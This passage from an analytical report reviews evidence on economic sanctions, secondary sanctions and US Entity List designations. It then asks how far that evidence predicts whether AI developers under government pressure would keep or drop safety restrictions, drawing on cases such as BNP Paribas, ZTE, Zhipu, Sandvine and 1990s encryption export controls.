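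Under the wider definition of success, senders got something in 46 percent of the cases that stopped at a threat (262 successes) and 37 percent of those that reached sanctions (314 successes). This comparison makes threats look more effective than they are, because a case in which a threat fails and sanctions follow is counted with the sanctions cases.

A more recent review by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) in *Economic Sanctions* puts the success rate at about a quarter for imposed sanctions and more than half when threats are included. The review also draws on a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, in which demands to change a specific policy failed more often than any other demand unrelated to security. This appears to conflict with Hufbauer's finding that modest demands succeed relatively often. However, the categories differ, because a "specific policy" can be large or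 small, while Hufbauer and colleagues sorted demands by difficulty. The database also bases its outcomes partly on the sender government's own announcements, and governments have reasons to claim success.

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer | 224 episodes, 1914–2014 | Goals partly met, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Target concedes without force | 4% |
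| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Full or partial compliance | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same | Compliance or settlement | 41% |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | Review of imposed sanctions | Target changes its policy | About 25% |
| Felbermayr and colleagues | Review of threats and sanctions | Target changes its policy | Over 50% |

### Why imposed sanctions fall on stubborn targets

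A government that expects to give in under sanctions does better to give in when threatened and avoid the damage. The governments that are sanctioned are therefore mostly the ones that can withstand it. This creates a selection effect in any dataset that counts only imposed sanctions, because it omits the cases where the threat was enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments are threatened, and 60 that depend heavily on the sender yield at once. The sender then sanctions the other 40, and four of those yield. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy worked in 64 of the 100 cases.

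*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of US sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programs. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws on sanctioning such programs. Since then, sanctions have failed to halt programs already under way, and only insulated, inward-looking regimes have started new ones. The record of imposed sanctions therefore consists largely of regimes that were unlikely to yield. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

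Miller supported the argument with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of US nonproliferation sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries stopped existing nuclear programs under American pressure, which seems to contradict the claim that sanctions can't halt a program under way. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller (2014) explains that a threat can stop an existing program if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began.

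The main problem with this evidence is that nobody can observe the nuclear programs that threats prevented. Other changes in the same years, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could also have discouraged new programs. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing American military support as well as trade, so they are weak evidence about economic pressure alone. Still, Miller's account explains both the decline in new programs and the poor record of sanctions against the remaining ones.

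Felbermayr and colleagues add that some targets bluff. They would give in under sanctions but first wait to see whether the sender will impose them. If the sender never carried out its threats, every target would wait, so the sender has to impose some sanctions that it expects to fail.

### BNP Paribas and the dollar

The datasets record whether a target government gives in, but secondary sanctions first have to change how banks and companies that deal with the target behave. These sanctions usually rely on the dollar, because banks settle most international dollar payments through accounts in New York.

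The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in June 2014 to plead guilty and pay $8.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. Between 2004 and 2012, it had moved billions of dollars through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions. The payment comprised more than $8.8 billion in forfeited money and a $140 million criminal fine, according to the department's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. Bloomberg's *BNP Paribas to Pay $8.8B in Sanctions Probe Plea Deal* reported that investigators suspected the bank of hiding about $30 billion in transactions.

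New York State's financial regulator took $2.24 billion of BNP Paribas's settlement and required the bank's chief operating officer to leave. It also made the bank suspend some of its dollar clearing (settling dollar payments for clients) for a year, according to *BNP Paribas to Plead Guilty and Pay $8.9 Billion*. A long ban on all dollar clearing could be worse for an international bank than the fine.

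Technically, BNP broke primary sanctions, because the payments passed through the United States. But the penalty affected other foreign banks much as a secondary sanction would have. They learned that Washington would make a European bank pay billions over business with third countries.

BNP complied after it was caught, while other banks over-complied by avoiding even business that the sanctions allowed. The clearest evidence of over-compliance came after the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016 and lifted most of the US secondary sanctions. Large European banks still stayed out of Iran. In May 2016 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met bankers in London to assure them that they could do legitimate business with Iran, but HSBC's chief legal officer publicly said the bank would not. Other US sanctions on Iran remained, and the banks were not confident they could avoid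 violating them.

Banks with little American business filled part of the gap. Koning (2024) cites the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that kept handling Iranian transactions after the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions in late 2011. The United States sanctioned it the following year, but a bank like this could do without access to the US financial system.

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, the United States lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017, and Cuba kept its political system. The BNP penalty explains little of these different outcomes, because it punished past payments and demanded nothing of the three sanctioned governments. It did make later threats to banks much more credible.

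### European companies and Iran

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and announced the return of US sanctions, which took effect in August and November. The European Union wanted to keep the agreement and tried to protect companies that stayed in Iran by updating its blocking statute. It had passed this law in 1996 in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to obey the listed US sanctions, makes foreign judgments based on them unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies sue for damage the sanctions cause. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions if staying in Iran would seriously harm it.

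The French oil company Total left Iran despite the statute. It held just over half of a gas project with a planned cost of nearly $5 billion, and had by then spent less than €40 million on it. Total explained that US banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, Americans held more than 30 percent of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States. Siemens, Maersk, Peugeot and Daimler also stopped or wound down business in Iran.

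Eric Lorber, in a reply to Hufbauer four years earlier, had written that the US Treasury makes foreign companies choose between working in American financial markets and working in Iran. The blocking statute didn't change that choice much, because companies still had to weigh a modest penalty in one country against the possible loss of their US business. They could also avoid the penalty by saying they had left Iran for commercial reasons, which was hard to disprove.

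In December 2021, the EU's highest court made it harder for companies to claim that they had dropped Iranian customers for reasons other than US sanctions. Bank Melli, a state-owned Iranian bank, had sued a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom for canceling its phone and internet contracts. The court held that if the evidence suggests a company acted to obey US sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason. But the court also told judges to weigh the losses the company would face if it kept the contracts, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States.

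Over-compliance sometimes hindered trade in goods that US sanctions exempt. Iranian importers of medicine and food struggled to find European banks that would take their payments. In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a company meant to make such trade possible without moving money across the Iranian border. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and an Iranian importer would pay an Iranian exporter. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies, in March 2020, and its owners closed it three years later. The system could avoid the dollar, but the companies using it still had American customers and lenders. Iran also exported too little to Europe to balance the accounts.

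China filled much of the gap by buying Iranian oil, largely through small private refineries with little business in the United States. Its largest companies were more careful. The state oil company CNPC, which was due to take over Total's share of the gas project, withdrew in 2019. Size and American exposure seem to be a better explanation than nationality for which companies stayed.

Iran did not meet the twelve demands Washington had published, which covered uranium enrichment, missiles and Iran's allies across the region. It kept to the nuclear limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent. Miller, in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), pointed to the lack of assurance that compliance would bring relief. Washington had reimposed sanctions even though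 Iran was keeping the agreement, and it had backed the overthrow of Libya's ruler eight years after he gave up his weapons programs.

Blocking statutes may be more effective where companies have less to lose from US sanctions. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that euro-area suppliers sold Cuba an average of $463 million a year in sensitive goods from 2021 to 2025, compared with $290 million from China. These suppliers fall under the blocking statute and could take payment in a currency that Washington doesn't control. Whether they would keep selling under heavier pressure depends on how much business each has in the United States.

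### Foreign banks and Russia

On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the US financial system for handling certain transactions tied to Russia's military industry. Such orders usually apply only to banks that act knowingly, but ThePrint reported that this one did not include that condition, so a bank could lose access over a payment it had misunderstood.

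Large banks reacted within weeks. Turkish banks stopped all transactions with Russia for a month, far more than the order covered, and Turkish exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39 percent lower than a year earlier, according to *The first round of U.S. secondary sanctions on Russia is working*. China's Chouzhou Commercial Bank was reportedly closing its Russian and Belarusian business. US deputy Treasury secretary Wally Adeyemo said large foreign banks were reacting because their Russian business "pales in comparison" to their dollar business, as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *US Treasury says threat to sanction 3rd-country banks has impacted Russian funding*.

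China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024. In May, a growing number of those companies began making arrangements with smaller Chinese banks, which took over some of the payments. Trade between China and Russia had fallen sharply after the order but began to recover in the second half of the year, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. Koning had suggested in June that China might offer up a "sacrificial bank or two", small enough to do without American business, to keep the trade going.

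Washington could have responded by punishing large Chinese banks, but that would have made it hard for American companies to pay Chinese factories and could have frozen supply chains for electronics and medicines. In Deccan Herald's *Why Haven't Sanctions Stopped Russia*, the former Treasury official Edward Fishman observed that many companies had violated the threatened sanctions, and asked whether Washington really wanted to strain its relations with China or the United Arab Emirates over those violations. The threat weakened with use because foreign companies could see which violations went unpunished.

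By 2025, Russia had large-scale workarounds for sanctions. *The Evolution of Sanctions* (Free Russia Foundation, 2025) reports that some 200 smaller Russian banks were still connected to SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, and that the "shadow fleet" of tankers that evade oil sanctions had grown from under 100 vessels in 2022 to as many as 600. Researchers at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describe shell companies in third countries that pass payments between Western banks and sanctioned Russian ones. The United States extended its enforcement to the countries where this trade had moved. According to CSIS, 17 percent of the names added under the main Russia sanctions authority were neither Russian nationals nor located in Russia, and most of these were in China, the Emirates and Turkey.

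The pressure cost Russia money. The Atlantic Council's *Russia Sanctions Database* shows that oil and gas revenue fell 22 percent in the first eleven months of 2025, and Free Russia Foundation, an advocacy group opposed to the Kremlin, says even Chinese investors had grown wary of secondary sanctions. But the Atlantic Council found that Russia's arms industry was still expanding. The order changed how banks behaved, but the Russian government, its ultimate target, kept fighting.

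### Why companies over-comply and who profits

Over-compliance makes sense for a company that earns little from a risky client. Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year from such a client and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that serving it will bring a penalty like BNP's. The expected loss is $8.9 million, so the bank drops the client, even though it probably would never have been punished. Paying lawyers to check whether the business is legal may cost more than the client is worth. There is also more to check. The main US sanctions list grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 to nearly 20,000, according to researchers at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. They add that little systematic evidence exists on how such listings affect banks' access to international payments.

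Trade data give a rough idea of the scale. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, Kwon and others found that sanctions, on average, reduce a target's trade with countries that did not impose them, even after allowing for the trade that normally shifts toward those countries. For Cuba, the harm done through third countries was greater than the harm from lost American trade. These figures combine over-compliance with legally required compliance, and researchers can't easily separate the two.

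Other countries gain by continuing to trade with the target. India and China bought about 26 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023, at a discount. Felbermayr and colleagues also report estimates that Russia's trade costs with China, India and Turkey fell so far after the invasion that the new trade could offset all its losses from the sanctions. Researchers call a country that rescues a target in this way a "black knight", though its motive may be profit as much as friendship. A target with such a partner can hold out much longer, but it has to sell its goods for less.

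### AI developers as targets

In all three cases, companies with a large American business mostly gave way, while the governments that the sanctions ultimately targeted acted in their own interests. An AI developer under pressure from its own government is in the position of the target, but its incentives are closer to those of Total or a Turkish bank. Pape thought modern states hold out because nationalism makes people willing to suffer, governments can organize substitutes, and rulers can shift the hardship onto people without power. These protections are much weaker for a company, whose staff can leave and whose investors can sell. So the success rates for sanctions against states probably understate how often a developer would give in.

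Two differences suggest that a domestic developer would be less likely than Total to give in. Total gave up only revenue when it left Iran, while a developer that drops a safety norm may also lose staff. A domestic company can also take its government to court, as Anthropic did in 2026, which makes it less certain that the punishment will last. Foreign developers vary more. A French company under American pressure resembles the friendly targets, which gave in 46 percent of the time. A Chinese company has a government that may support it, so it more closely resembles the antagonists, which gave in 18 percent of the time. These analogies are loose because the percentages describe the behavior of governments, not companies.

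Felbermayr and colleagues list precise demands among the conditions that make threats more effective. The demand for an "all lawful uses" term meets this condition well, but a demand that a model contain no hidden refusals does not, because compliance is so hard to prove that the developer might reasonably doubt that relief would follow. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) gives three conditions for success: credible relief, the sender's ability to impose and bear costs, and the target's lack of alternatives.

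The alternatives open to a developer blacklisted by the US government depend on who its customers are. Small banks could serve Russia because they had no dollar business to protect, and a customer that sells nothing to the US government similarly has no government contracts to lose. A developer that sells mainly to hospitals, foreign companies and individuals could keep most of its revenue, while one that relies on defense contractors could not. Either would have fewer alternatives for computing power, because the big cloud companies have the same reasons for caution that the large banks had, and no small supplier could easily replace them.

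The legal threat to third parties was also stronger in the sanctions cases. A bank that ignored the Russia order could lose its access to the dollar, whereas no statute backed the boycott announced against Anthropic. Even so, the Turkish banks did far more than the law required, and European banks avoided Iran even after Washington had invited them back. A developer can't count on its customers to read an order narrowly, or to return promptly when the government withdraws it.

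The selection effect applies to developers too. A developer that removes a restriction after a private warning leaves no court record, and perhaps no public sign that the restriction existed. The disputes that become public involve the companies most willing or able to resist, so Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of how often private pressure succeeds.

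## Firm-level studies of entity listings

The sanctions datasets mostly record what governments did under pressure. The Entity List gives more direct evidence about companies, because the US Commerce Department names individual firms on known dates and researchers can follow their sales, staff and patents afterwards. Most of this research covers Chinese companies. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) counted 1,097 Chinese firms among the list's 3,313 entries. The department never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before 2018, but it has added about 140 a year since then.

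### How a listing works

A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decides who goes on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restated in a January rule that the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The list was created in 1997 to keep goods from makers of weapons of mass destruction. The grounds have since broadened, and in 2020 the committee listed companies for helping China build up disputed outposts in the South China Sea.

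The license requirement binds suppliers, not the listed company. In practice it covers all items under US export rules, though it could cover only some of them. For most listed Chinese firms, officials also apply a "presumption of denial", refusing a license unless the supplier gives a strong reason to grant it.

Some entries carry a footnote that applies the foreign direct product rule. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) describes how the measures against Huawei cut the company off from newer chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

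While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an older standard applies, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A listing restricts the named company and its branches but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. China paused its new export controls on rare earths in exchange for the suspension, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), so the relief did not depend on any affiliate changing its conduct. The suspension has now been extended into January 2027.

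A listed company can ask to be removed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that an application takes 15 hours to prepare. But removal requires a unanimous committee vote, while a majority is enough to add a company. Albertson and colleagues describe removals as rare and often due to clerical errors.

### What listings cost American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured how US companies are affected when the US government restricts their Chinese customers. They identified every Chinese entity added to the Entity List and two related Commerce Department lists, then used a database of business relationships to find those entities' American suppliers.

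The share-price analysis covers 250 events involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. It compares how each supplier's shares moved around the announcement with how they would normally have moved with the market. Within 20 days, suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion across all 156.

Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with American exporters to China of similar size, in the same industry, whose customers had not been listed. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, their workforce by 6.6 percent, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Banks gave them smaller term loans, charged them higher interest margins and required repayment sooner. When a customer was listed in several rounds, the researchers kept a supplier in the sample only if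 the first round had caused the supplier's largest share-price fall. This rule removed 17 of the 156 cases and probably made the estimated damage somewhat larger, though they report similar, noisier results without the rule.

In the three years after a listing, the suppliers gained no significant number of customers in the United States or in allied countries to replace those they lost. They also over-complied, becoming 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list and forming 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. The increase in ended relationships was from a low base, since the average affected supplier ended only about one such relationship every two years. It shows that suppliers became cautious about unlisted firms too, but not that most of them left China.

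CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, that export controls should be judged by whether American firms stay ahead of foreign competitors, not by lost sales. On this view, the greater danger is that those competitors sell to China whatever American firms cannot. The reply is a reasonable defense of the policy, but it accepts that the suppliers lose money. If a government ordered chipmakers and cloud companies to cut off a large AI developer, they would also lose a customer and have a reason to lobby against the order.

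### What listings do to the companies on the list

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, studied the listed companies themselves. They matched the Chinese firms on the list to a commercial database of company accounts and found enough data for 149 of 1,227. They compared these firms with similar ones that were not on the list, using accounts from 2012 to 2024.

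On average over the five years after a listing, revenue was 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, total assets were 36 percent lower and employment was 33 percent lower. The gap in revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. The companies used up cash, but their solvency did not change significantly and they mostly seemed able to pay their debts. This last finding partly reflects how the sample was chosen, since it included only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after their listing.

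The fall in revenue is surprising, since a listing restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that products without American parts may be worse, that companies may be unable to fill their orders, or that customers may treat the listing as a warning and leave. They could not separate these explanations. The last would matter most to an AI developer under a different kind of government designation, which could drive away customers in the same way without cutting off any supplies. In the earlier invented example, the developer gave up its restriction once 22.5 percent of its other business was at stake. The average listed firm lost more than that in its first year, but an unknown part of the loss came from missing inputs.

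Listed companies found other suppliers more easily than American suppliers found other customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the total number of suppliers to listed Chinese firms did not change significantly, because new Chinese suppliers replaced the American ones. Non-American companies that already sold to them earned more revenue. For years, Chinese chipmakers bought machines that US controls did not cover from the Dutch company ASML, until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

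Researchers disagree more about the effect on research. In a World Bank study, Cao and colleagues followed the patents of about 28,000 Chinese firms, 182 of which the United States had listed. Their main comparison matched each firm listed from 2013 to 2019 with a firm in the same sector that had a similar patent record. Listed firms applied for 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14.0 percent fewer after adjusting for patent citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. The decline was smaller among firms with the largest stocks of patents.

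Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that entity listings did not increase research spending between 2015 and 2022. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, by contrast, reports that both research spending and patent applications rose after an entity listing among companies traded on China's domestic stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. The increase was concentrated in firms with strong competitors and high costs. Companies that can sell shares to the public can more easily pay for extra research, so this result may not extend to smaller private firms.

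*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger increase, but it studied a different policy. In 2007 the United States began requiring a license to export certain products to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were meant for military use. Chinese buyers that Washington had approved in advance could get exemptions. Chinese firms that had imported these products raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent, compared with firms that had imported products Washington had considered restricting but did not. The Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

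These results conflict less than they appear to. If a company loses access to a part, it or its Chinese suppliers can hire engineers to copy it, but the knowledge it loses with its American co-inventors cannot be bought quickly. An AI developer may need both chips and American co-inventors.

### Why the comparison group is a problem

The United States lists firms that work with the military, lead in a sensitive technology or have broken export rules. Before matching, listed firms had nearly five times the average revenue of the other firms in the MITRE database. Such companies might have grown or shrunk differently from the rest of their industry even without being listed.

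The researchers deal with this by comparing changes over time. They assume that the listed firms and the matched firms would have followed parallel paths without the listing, and when they check earlier years, the two groups mostly did. But researchers can match firms on size, industry and past patents, but not on whatever led officials to list one and not the other. If Beijing subsidizes the companies Washington lists, the estimates will understate the damage. If Washington also bars investment in those companies, the estimates will count harm from that ban as an effect of the Entity List.

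The study of the 2007 rule has a better comparison group, because officials came close to restricting both sets of products. But officials did not choose at random either. They were more likely to leave out products that had less military value or that China could easily get from other countries, so importers of restricted products may have had more to replace.

The studies have a larger gap on safety norms, because they measure sales, jobs, loans and patents but not whether a company stopped doing what the United States had listed it for. That evidence has to come from individual companies.

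### SenseTime and Zhipu

In October 2019 the Commerce Department listed eight Chinese technology companies over the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which developed facial recognition, and iFlytek, which developed speech recognition. The department listed SenseTime even though it had sold its stake in a Xinjiang policing venture that April. The notice set no conditions for getting off the list.

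The listing did not stop SenseTime's growth at first. Its revenue rose from about 1.9 billion yuan in 2018 to 3.0 billion in 2019 and 4.7 billion in 2021, according to its filings. SenseTime argued in its prospectus that the restrictions applied only to the listed subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, so legally separate companies in the group could still buy American technology. The Affiliates Rule would close only part of this gap, since it would cover companies that Beijing SenseTime owns but not its parent or sister companies.

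In December 2021, just before SenseTime was due to sell shares in Hong Kong, the US Treasury put it on a different list from the Entity List and barred Americans from investing in it. This made it harder for SenseTime to raise money. The company postponed the sale, excluded American investors and raised about $740 million later that month, with state-backed Chinese funds among the main buyers.

SenseTime's revenue then fell to about 3.4 billion yuan in 2023. Its business with city governments, which included video surveillance, shrank from nearly half of revenue in 2021 to a small share. Chinese cities were short of money in those years and SenseTime was moving into generative AI, so the decline is weak evidence that US pressure led the company to adopt a safety norm. The camera maker Hikvision, listed on the same day, reportedly ended several Xinjiang contracts in late 2024. That is better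 evidence of changed conduct, but it came five years after the listing and did not get the company off the list.

The US added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, to the Entity List in January 2025. US officials alleged that it was working with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that it already had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Because Zhipu denies the alleged conduct, it can hardly announce that it has stopped, and there is no public sign that it changed any government work.

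Zhipu had little trouble finding customers or investors. Its revenue rose from about 125 million yuan in 2023 to 312 million in 2024, and it earned 191 million in the first half of 2025, just after its entity listing. Most of its customers are Chinese businesses, which have less reason than a multinational company to worry about American rules. A year after the entity listing, Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu. By mid-2026 its market value had reached $119 billion, according to Caproasia (2026), a wealth-management news site.

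A column on Stockopedia, an investors' website, gives a less favorable account of the share sale. It says tension between the United States and China had reduced venture capital funding, so Zhipu and its rival MiniMax went public unusually early, while still making heavy losses. But MiniMax faced the same shortage without being on the Entity List, so Zhipu's place on the list can explain little of the shortage.

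The listing's effect on Zhipu's access to chips is hard to isolate for the same reason. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, and in November 2026 it added controls on remote access to them. Zhipu would have lacked those chips even without the listing. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips.

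Zhipu's release policy doesn't show a clear effect of the listing either. The company published the weights of its main 2025 models, which makes usage restrictions nearly impossible to enforce. DeepSeek and Alibaba did the same that year without being on the list, so competition among Chinese developers is a more likely reason.

### Listings without a demand, and companies that won relief

Schelling argued that for coercion to work, the target must know what to do and believe that doing it will end the pain. Most entity listings meet neither requirement. The published notice gives a reason but usually no condition for removal, and a single department can block removal by voting against it. A company in this position does better to find new suppliers than to change its conduct. Listings would then affect what companies can build and who sells to whom much more than they affect safety norms.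 The New York Fed results on new Chinese suppliers fit this argument well.

The Chinese telecommunications company ZTE is the best-known exception. The Commerce Department listed it in March 2016 for evading US sanctions on Iran but issued temporary licenses that let it keep buying American parts while it cooperated. A year later ZTE pleaded guilty, agreed to a penalty of up to $1.19 billion and came off the list.

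In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved in its export violations. It imposed a denial order, which is harsher than a listing because it bars American exports to a company outright. ZTE, which depended on American chips, halted its main operations within weeks. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and pay for a compliance team that the department would choose. The department lifted the order in July.

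ZTE changed its conduct because it could not operate without American parts and because the US government had told it exactly what to do. The settlement was also partly a result of diplomacy, since President Trump wanted a deal and had publicly promised to help the company get back into business. The conduct at issue was breaking US export law, and ZTE did not have to accept any limit on how its customers used its products.

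Sandvine's case comes closer to a safety norm, because a listing led the company to limit who could use its products. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment for inspecting internet traffic, in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. Sandvine said it would leave 56 countries it considered undemocratic, added human rights experts to its leadership and promised part of its profits to groups that defend internet freedom. The department removed it from the list that October.

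The American components distributor Arrow Electronics obtained relief even faster. The bureau listed some of Arrow's Asian affiliates in October 2025 over American parts found in drones flown by Iranian-backed groups. Caixin (2025) reported that the bureau let Arrow return to normal business ten days after the company took action.

Commerce's Unverified List is also designed to work this way. Commerce adds a foreign company when it cannot confirm who is using American goods or for what purpose. Crosignani and colleagues explain that the company comes off once officials complete their check. If they cannot do so within 60 days, they begin moving it to the Entity List. The company therefore knows what it has to do, the deadline and the consequence of missing it.

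In all these cases a company could meet the government's demand and stay in business, which is much harder when the government objects to what the company is able to do. If Washington's concern about Zhipu is that a capable Chinese developer will strengthen China's military, a promise to refuse military customers would be difficult to verify and would not make the model less capable. Sandvine could name the countries it was leaving, and outsiders could check. It was also a private company in an allied country, and no government was pressing it to keep its customers. A Chinese developer that openly refused to serve China's military would face pressure from Beijing as well.

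Listings rarely change safety norms at most Chinese AI developers, but this reflects how Washington has used the list more than what the list can do. A government that wanted a developer to add a safeguard could specify in the listing notice both the safeguard and the test for getting off the list. The same method would work for a government that wanted a developer to drop a safeguard.

### Notice before a public label

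A US appeals court considered in August 2026 how much the government must tell a company about the accusations against it before listing it, so that the company can respond. The case concerned another list, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires it to publish. The list had 188 companies by August 2026, according to Xiao (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, sued over its inclusion. In its complaint, Hesai described a damaged reputation, a falling share price and lost business, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

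In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the company. They applied a test that is met when the government has both harmed someone's reputation and taken away a legal right. The Pentagon's label did both, because listed companies automatically lose the chance to compete for certain federal contracts and grants. Hesai did not have to name a contract it had wanted. Before finalizing the label, the Pentagon should have given Hesai the unclassified evidence and a real opportunity to answer it.

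The government argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state. The judges found no specific reason to expect this from Hesai, which is publicly traded and was already on the list when the Pentagon issued the decision under review. They also refused to assume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference. Hesai won a hearing, but the judges left the label in place while the Pentagon corrects its procedure, and the Pentagon had already named Hesai again on its June 2026 list.

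The ruling does not cover the Entity List, which the Commerce Department can change without advance notice, but its reasoning might apply there too. The judges relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a named woman. The Entity List similarly names companies that sellers may not supply. Commerce would have a better argument for secrecy than the Pentagon had, because a company warned of a listing could stockpile chips before it took effect. But without a warning, the company cannot offer to change its conduct before its suppliers and banks react.

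## Historical comparisons: encryption, satellites, armed drones and nuclear exports

An entity listing targets one company, and most of the listings researchers have studied are recent. Older export rules covered whole industries, some for decades, so enough time has passed to see which restraints lasted. These rules were closer to general regulation than to coercion, because no single company could bargain them away. But they changed how much a safe or restrained product cost compared with its rivals, and an AI developer under pressure has to make a similar comparison.

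### Encryption and export-grade keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law treated most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's approval to sell it abroad. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls served to delay the spread of codes that American intelligence agencies could not break and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built. In 1992, the government and a software trade group agreed on an easier export process for mass-market programs with keys of no more than 40 bits.

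A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long a machine would take to try every key at a billion keys a second, a speed chosen for illustration.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

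Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Even so, in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine it had built for the purpose.

The export rules also capped some public keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret, at 512 bits. An attacker can break the most common kind by factoring a 512-bit number, which is faster than trying every possible key. Researchers first factored a number of this size in 1999.

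Programming a longer key cost little. According to the National Research Council, marketing, supporting and maintaining two editions of the same product cost more. American vendors made about half their sales abroad, so many had good reason to ship the weaker, exportable edition to everyone. Netscape offered two editions of its web browser. The online edition used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it, while the boxed edition for the United States and Canada supported keys of up to 128 bits. Downloading was easier, so the weaker edition was much more common even in the United States, where no law limited encryption.

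Other companies made deals with the US government. According to Tech Monitor, Lotus used 56-bit keys in its Domino software but gave the government 16 of the bits, so the government had to guess only 40 while everyone else had to guess all 56. The government also offered to let companies export longer keys if they adopted "key recovery", which keeps a copy of each key available to the authorities. Within the encryption story, these deals most resemble the pressure on AI developers because the government offered market access in return for a weaker safeguard.

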